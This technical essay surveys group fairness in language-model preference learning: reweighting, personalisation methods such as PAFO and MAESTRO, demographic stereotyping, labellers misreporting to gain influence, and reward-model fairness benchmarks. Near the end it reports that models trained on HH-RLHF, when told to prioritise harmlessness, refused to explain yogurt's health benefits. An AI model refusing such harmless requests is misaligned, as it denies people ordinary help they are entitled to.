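With preference pairs, averaging each person's loss before setting the weights would help distinguish people the model serves badly from people who mislabeled a few pairs. In this example, the average loss on contested pairs is 0.24 for a majority member and 1.88 for a minority member, so a few mistakes no longer make someone look badly served. But averaging requires many labels from each person and a record of who gave them, which is the same information a developer would need to infer the groups.

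## What reweighting costs other groups and what it cannot fix

A model can serve a group badly because the group supplied too few preference pairs, because its preferences are harder to learn, or because it wants a different answer to the same prompt than everyone else does. Giving the group's data extra weight has a different effect in each case.

### Scarcity, difficulty and conflict

Suppose there are two groups, and each prefers one of two answers 90% of the time. A reward model learns one number, $\theta_u$, for each group's prompts, and the reward gap is $f_u\theta_u$. The constant $f_u$ measures how clearly the model represents whatever the group cares about. Training minimises

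$$-\sum_u w_u\big[0.9\log\sigma(f_u\theta_u)+0.1\log\sigma(-f_u\theta_u)\big]+0.01\sum_u\theta_u^2$$

where $w_u$ is the group's share of the total weight. The last term is a common penalty on large parameters, which keeps the model close to indifference unless the data push it away.

In the scarcity case, the groups ask about different things, both have $f_u=1$, and the first group supplies 5% of the pairs. In the difficulty case, the groups supply equal numbers of pairs but the first has $f_u=0.3$. In the conflict case, the groups label the same prompt, share a single $\theta$ and want opposite answers, and the first group again supplies 5% of the pairs. The table shows the probability that the reward model assigns to each group's preferred answer.

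| Cause | First group's share of weight | First group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | 5% → 50% | 65% → 83% | 86% → 83% |
| Difficulty | 50% → 90% | 64% → 70% | 83% → 72% |
| Conflict | 5% → 50% | 17% → 50% | 83% → 50% |

Under scarcity, the small group gains 18 points and the large group loses about 3. Under difficulty, extra weight still helps the group that receives it, but the other group loses twice what that group gains. If the model did not represent the relevant feature ($f_u=0$), no weight would help. Under conflict, the two probabilities add to 100%, so every point that one group gains comes from the other.

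Even when a group has little data, giving it more weight increases its influence on the model without adding information about what it prefers. If a group supplies 20 pairs, its measured preference has a margin of error of about 13 points, whatever weight those pairs receive. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which reweights groups in a different kind of training, warns that preference datasets typically have even fewer examples per group, so reweighting every group is more likely to amplify noise. Learning from other groups' data can help more than reweighting, as it did for the smallest minorities in Mukherjee and colleagues' film-review test.

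Conflict between groups becomes harsher when training makes the language model concentrate on one answer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two groups of almost equal size that want opposite answers. Without a KL penalty, RLHF always gives the answer with slightly more support, so a tiny change in the groups' shares can switch everybody from one answer to the other. A developer who sets group weights in such a dispute is in effect choosing which answer everybody gets.

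### Giving different users different answers

The conflict disappears if the model can condition its answer on the user's group, as in GR-DPO, or on the user's past choices or stated preference. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use a set of models trained for different preferences. A system can pick the model that best matches what the user asked for, or show answers from several models side by side. It can also pick a model at random each time, which preserves variety but does not match answers to users.

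*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of conditioning and weighting. Its experiments use two constructed test populations in which some preferences are rare. In DSP, each simulated user has one of five preference types, three of which are minority types with 5% of users each. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support from others.

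The PAFO method first trains a personalised reward model on data from all users. This model scores answers using a user's identifier and some of the user's past choices. PAFO then fine-tunes a copy of the model on each minority group to make a specialist for that group. Finally, it trains a single model on the actual labels and on the probabilities that the matching specialist assigns to each pair of answers. This last stage, called distillation, removes the need for a group label when using the finished model.

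| Reward model | Personal-LLM: minority / majority accuracy | DSP: minority / majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everybody | 56.7 / 87.9 | 31.5 / 78.8 |
| Personalised | 70.3 / 89.3 | 69.7 / 78.4 |
| Personalised, with extra weight for the minority | 73.3 / 90.1 | 72.7 / 76.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the minority only | 86.7 / 74.5 | 82.7 / 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 / 91.1 | 74.5 / 78.7 |

On DSP, the single reward model did much worse than guessing for the minority. A model that had merely learned too little would score near 50%, so this is a sign that the groups' preferences conflict. Personalisation alone raised the minority's accuracy by 38 points. Giving the minority extra weight then raised its accuracy by another 3 points but lowered the majority's by 2. Because the majority was 85% of users, overall accuracy fell from 77.1% to 75.8%. PAFO added 5 points for the minority without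 that loss. Most of the improvement over a single reward therefore came from using information about the user.

Personalisation does not guarantee this. Two other personalised methods scored 50.3% and 34.0% for the minority in Personal-LLM, both worse than the single reward model. PAFO also remained 8 to 12 points behind the minority specialists. The specialists' results show that the minority's preferences were learnable, but giving that group all the weight led to poor accuracy for the majority.

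### Which preferences to train on

Conditioning a model on preferences still requires choosing which preferences to train on, because the model can learn to follow some better than others. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) studies this using prompts that begin with weights on goals, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its scores on those goals.

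They prove a simple result about training on the average. Suppose a hard region of preferences has probability $\varepsilon$. Compared with a robust model, another model earns $\delta$ more reward on every other preference and $\delta$ less in the hard region. Its average advantage is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta-\varepsilon\,\delta=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\delta$$

This is positive whenever the hard region has probability below one half, so average training favors the model that does worse there. The example uses an equal gain and loss, but with $\varepsilon=0.1$, average training would favor that model even if its loss in the hard region were up to nine times as large as its gain elsewhere.

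The two groups of preferences in this result need not conflict, since the model can read each user's preference and answer accordingly. Lee and colleagues also prove that if a model comes close to the best possible result for every preference, it comes equally close to the best worst-case result. The sacrifice is therefore a case of difficulty, caused by the limits of one model's capacity and training.

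Their remedy, MAESTRO, trains against an adversary that chooses the preferences:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

$J_w$ is the average reward under preference $w$. $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random weights that add up to 1, and $\alpha$ determines which mixtures are common. In each round, MAESTRO draws preferences, scores the model's answers, shifts $\alpha$ towards the preferences with low scores, and trains on preferences from the new distribution. Using a distribution keeps training from jumping from one worst-case preference to another.

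Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B this way and compared the results with those of five other methods. The table shows the reward for the worst-served preference and the average reward across preferences. It leaves out one of the five, which trains a separate model for every preference.

| Pair of goals | Worst: MAESTRO / best alternative | Average: MAESTRO / best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful | **0.76** / 0.41 | **1.32** / 1.12 |
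| Humorous and helpful | **1.08** / 0.67 | **1.51** / 1.23 |
| Good and faithful summaries | −0.28 / **−0.18** | 0.60 / **0.67** |

On the first two pairs, MAESTRO did better than the alternatives, both for the worst-served preference and on average. The alternatives differ from it in more than the choice of preferences, so a comparison with three fixed distributions better isolates the adversary's effect. The distribution that concentrated on even mixtures was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, so a developer could not have known in advance which fixed distribution would work. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs.

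The method helps less when the goals hardly conflict. The scorers for harmlessness and helpfulness gave the same answer the higher score in only 26% of pairs, whereas those for the two summary goals did so in 44%, close to the 50% expected if the scores were unrelated. The researchers also chose the preference percentages themselves, and these do not represent the preferences of any group of people.

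### The cost of knowing the user

PAFO requires a user identifier and past choices, which new or anonymous users lack, so they may get the majority's answers. Other users may not want a company to record that they are religious or poor. MAESTRO avoids this by having users state a preference, but they would need to know which trade-off they want, and PRISM participants' stated values only weakly predicted the reasons for their choices.

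A developer could ask for demographic details instead, but this risks stereotyping. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 55 World Values Survey questions that 1,000 people had answered. Giving the models each person's age, education, occupation and similar details brought five of the seven closer to the people's answers. With GPT-5.1, the average correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.61.

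The answers also moved towards the middle of each demographic group. For 81% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. The highest rate was 83%, for Qwen2.5-72B. Another randomly chosen member of the group would be closer than the person about 50% of the time.

This is partly because profiles contain limited information. A model that knew only someone's demographics and always predicted their group's typical answer would score 100% on this measure, even though that answer may be the best available guess. The guess will often be wrong, because demographics only weakly predict individual preferences.

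Conversation history reduced the pull towards the group. When simulated career-advice conversations replaced profiles, GPT-5.1's rate fell from 81% to 32%, but its correlation with people's answers was 0.54, lower than with no information about them. In 80 real conversations from PRISM, history reduced the pull for three of four models. A developer has some reason to prefer conversation history to demographic labels, but there is little evidence yet that it identifies what people want.

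### Misreporting to gain influence

Reweighting assumes that people label honestly, but anyone who understands how a developer combines labels may gain by misreporting. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) illustrates this with an expert panel that averages its members' estimates. A member who thinks the others' estimates are too low can raise the average by reporting a number higher than their true estimate.

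People can use the same trick with comparisons. In the earlier Borda example, 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, so B wins with a Borda count of 70% against 60% for A. If the majority falsely puts B last, B's count drops to 40% and A wins. A wins even if only just over a third of the majority does this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* therefore treats data collection as a problem of designing incentives.

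A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. It also shows that a single dishonest labeller can make the results of another method, which maximises estimated average welfare, almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the labeller exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about, which steers the model away from what everyone else wants.

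A strategyproof method, under which no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences, achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, where $k$ is the number of labellers. With 40 labellers, that is 2.5%. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or only ever choose between two fixed options.

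Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that fits a list of feature weights to each labeller, takes the median weight on each feature, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose five people's true weights on a feature are −3, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the last person reports 40, the average rises from 1.4 to 8.6, but the median stays at 2. Under assumptions that include being able to adjust each feature independently, nobody can gain much by lying, and the possible gain shrinks as people supply more labels.

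Unfortunately, the median limits the influence of minorities as much as it limits the influence of liars. The person at −3 has no more influence on it than someone at 1 would. If 80% of people want a positive weight and 20% want a negative one, the median is positive however strongly the minority feels.

Kim and colleagues' method protects minorities better because it limits how much a group can gain instead of trying to prevent all gains. If a share $s$ of people rank an answer first, then even if they misreport, the model gives that answer with probability at most

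$$\gamma_1 s+\gamma_2,\qquad \gamma_1>0,\quad \gamma_1+\gamma_2=1$$

With $\gamma_1=0.8$, a group with a 10% share could raise its favourite to at most 28%. The method also guarantees each group's favourite at least some fraction of the group's share.

It needs no group labels, because comparisons limit how large each group can be. Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every rival, so the group cannot be larger than the answer's lowest share of votes against any rival. In the honest version of the Borda example, these limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. They add up to 100%, so the true shares must equal them, though in other cases several divisions may fit. As usual with proportional answers, the drawback is that people often get an answer that someone else wanted.

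People can also lie about which group they belong to. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes this problem in citizens' assemblies, where two common selection methods let dishonest volunteers raise their chances of selection by almost 100 percentage points. Giving a small group a large weight creates a similar danger. If a group's 20 pairs carry half the total weight, an outsider who claims membership and adds 20 more pairs gets a quarter of the total weight.

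It is unclear how often labellers misreport their preferences. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) discusses misreporting for influence or payment, but contractors often don't know how a developer will combine their labels and may not care. The risk is probably greater in public consultations on divisive subjects, where participants care about the result and developers want to explain how they will combine responses.

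### Who draws the groups

Worst-group training protects only the groups that someone has defined. Suppose a model's accuracy is 50% for rural religious people and urban secular people, and 80% for urban religious people and rural secular people. If the four groups are equally large, accuracy is 65% for religious, secular, rural and urban people overall. An audit by religion or location alone would find no inequality, although half the population gets results no better than chance.

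A developer can divide people into finer groups, but Wu and Bodhwani warn that this increases sampling error and encourages unsupported assumptions about the people in each group. Inferring groups from people's choices avoids demographic categories, but the developer still decides how many groups to look for. Someone who wants to reduce a minority's influence can abuse that decision by splitting the majority into several groups and giving every group equal weight.

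These problems are a reason for developers to choose and publish the groups before seeing the results, and to check the model under several different ways of dividing people into groups. They don't justify a return to pooled training, which implicitly gives the most weight to whoever supplies the most labels. When a developer names the groups, other people can at least dispute the choice.

### Preferences that should not gain weight

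Some people want a model to help them harass a neighbour or to confirm a dangerous medical belief. They may well be a minority that the model serves badly, in which case a max-min objective would give them priority. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) suggests that treating preferences as uniform may be reasonable for subjects such as factuality and safety.

Conditioning raises the same problem. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a user asks which animals to hunt for fun. The model lists some when the prompt sets helpfulness to 100%, and refuses when it sets harmlessness to 100%. Letting users choose is sensible for hunting, but if a deployed model accepted the same instruction for bomb-making, users could turn off its safeguards. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) also found a "personalization tax", in which fitting individual preferences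 can make a model less safe and worse at reasoning. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

One reply is to separate limits from weights. A developer can first decide which answers the model must never give, and then apply a welfare rule to the rest:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u V_u(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_\pi(\text{prohibited answer})\le c$$

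Here $c$ is a very small probability. A group that wants prohibited answers then cannot get them just because it is badly served, but its other preferences still count.

The developer still has to decide what to prohibit, and a broad definition would remove many legitimate minority preferences. In OpenAI's public consultation, much of the disagreement with the company's rules concerned political, sexual and graphic content. Automated definitions can also fail. When Lee and colleagues' prompt put most of the weight on harmlessness, models trained on HH-RLHF refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt, and the reward model gave those refusals high scores. Limits therefore seem easier to defend when they are narrow and concern serious harm, with disagreements about tone, religion or politics left to the weighting.

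### From experiments to deployed models

The experiments on protecting groups differ from deployed chatbots in several ways.

| Study | Source of preferences | Task | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues | Survey answers from five countries | Choosing a survey option | Gemma-2B |
| Srewa and colleagues | Survey answers, with another model filling the gaps | Predicting or ranking survey options | Three small language models |
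| Chakraborty and colleagues | GPT-4 playing 80 users per dataset | Answering 50 open-ended prompts | Tulu2-7B |
| Lee and colleagues | Percentages for two or three goals | Open-ended answers and summaries | Llama-2-7B |
| Oh and colleagues | PRISM participants from seven countries | Predicting choices between answers | Reward models |

None of them trained a frontier model and then asked members of a minority to judge its answers in conversation.

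Surveys record real opinions from identifiable groups, but people with opposite opinions may like the same reply, as with Stray and colleagues' balanced answers. Tests based on surveys may therefore exaggerate conflict over opinions, and they don't measure disagreements about length or style.

Results also depend on how the researcher words the prompt, so a gain of a few points with one wording may disappear with another. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that giving models a national identity slightly improved their average fit to people in India and the US but tended to worsen it for the UK and South Africa. Switching to a minimal prompt format improved the fit by 11.7 points. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports marked differences between telling a model about the user, asking it to play a person and asking it to predict that person's answer.

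Testing on simulated users probably makes these methods look better than they are. Researchers know how many groups they created, and the members of each group follow the same clear rule. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm sorted all its simulated users correctly, but real people change their minds, belong to several groups and sometimes have no preference.

The effect of model size is harder to predict. A larger model may represent unusual preferences better, which would make them easier to learn without reweighting, and it can follow stated preferences more easily. Lee and colleagues found that instructions alone barely changed the answers of Llama-2-7B without special training, but current models follow instructions far better, so they may benefit less from such training. A larger model would not remove the conflict between groups that must share a single answer. It may even worsen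 stereotyping. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the share of people affected by the pull towards the group rose from 28% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 55% with the 70-billion-parameter one.

### A benchmark that measures equal scores

Reward models are easier to test directly. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) built a group-fairness benchmark for them in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. The groups are researchers in eight disciplines, such as physics, economics and computer science. The team collected 2,000 paper titles and abstracts from each discipline, turned each title into a request for an abstract, and had reward models score the real abstract. They argue that a fair model should give every discipline the same average score, because experts wrote all the abstracts.

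All eight reward models failed this test. For each model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines had significantly different average rewards. Most models also favoured similar sets of disciplines.

The benchmark measures how reward models treat text from different groups. It does not measure how well the models fit those groups' preferences, since no physicist or economist compared any answers. Song and colleagues distinguish their definition of fairness from the one used in MaxMin-RLHF, and note that testing fit would require annotators from each group.

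Unequal average rewards across disciplines need not affect the trained language model, because training depends only on the reward gaps between answers to the same prompt. A developer could equalize the averages and pass the benchmark by adding a constant to the rewards for each discipline's prompts, without changing what any user receives. The averages would matter more if the developer used the scores to filter prompts or to decide which group was worst off.

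The evidence that better reward models are fairer is also weak. Song and colleagues divide the largest difference between groups by the model's average score, which gives percentages from 9.8% to 263%, and one of −112%. Adding 10 points to every score would change these percentages but not the model's behaviour. The two top-ranked reward models had the smallest percentages, but the statistical evidence of differences between disciplines was second-strongest for one of them, Nemotron-4-340B.

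*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) comes closer to measuring fit. It compares reward models' scores for the possible answers to OpinionQA's survey questions with the opinions of each demographic group. Some reward models matched people's opinions more closely than others, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar for all of them. Replacing one of these models with another would therefore probably not change which groups are matched worst.
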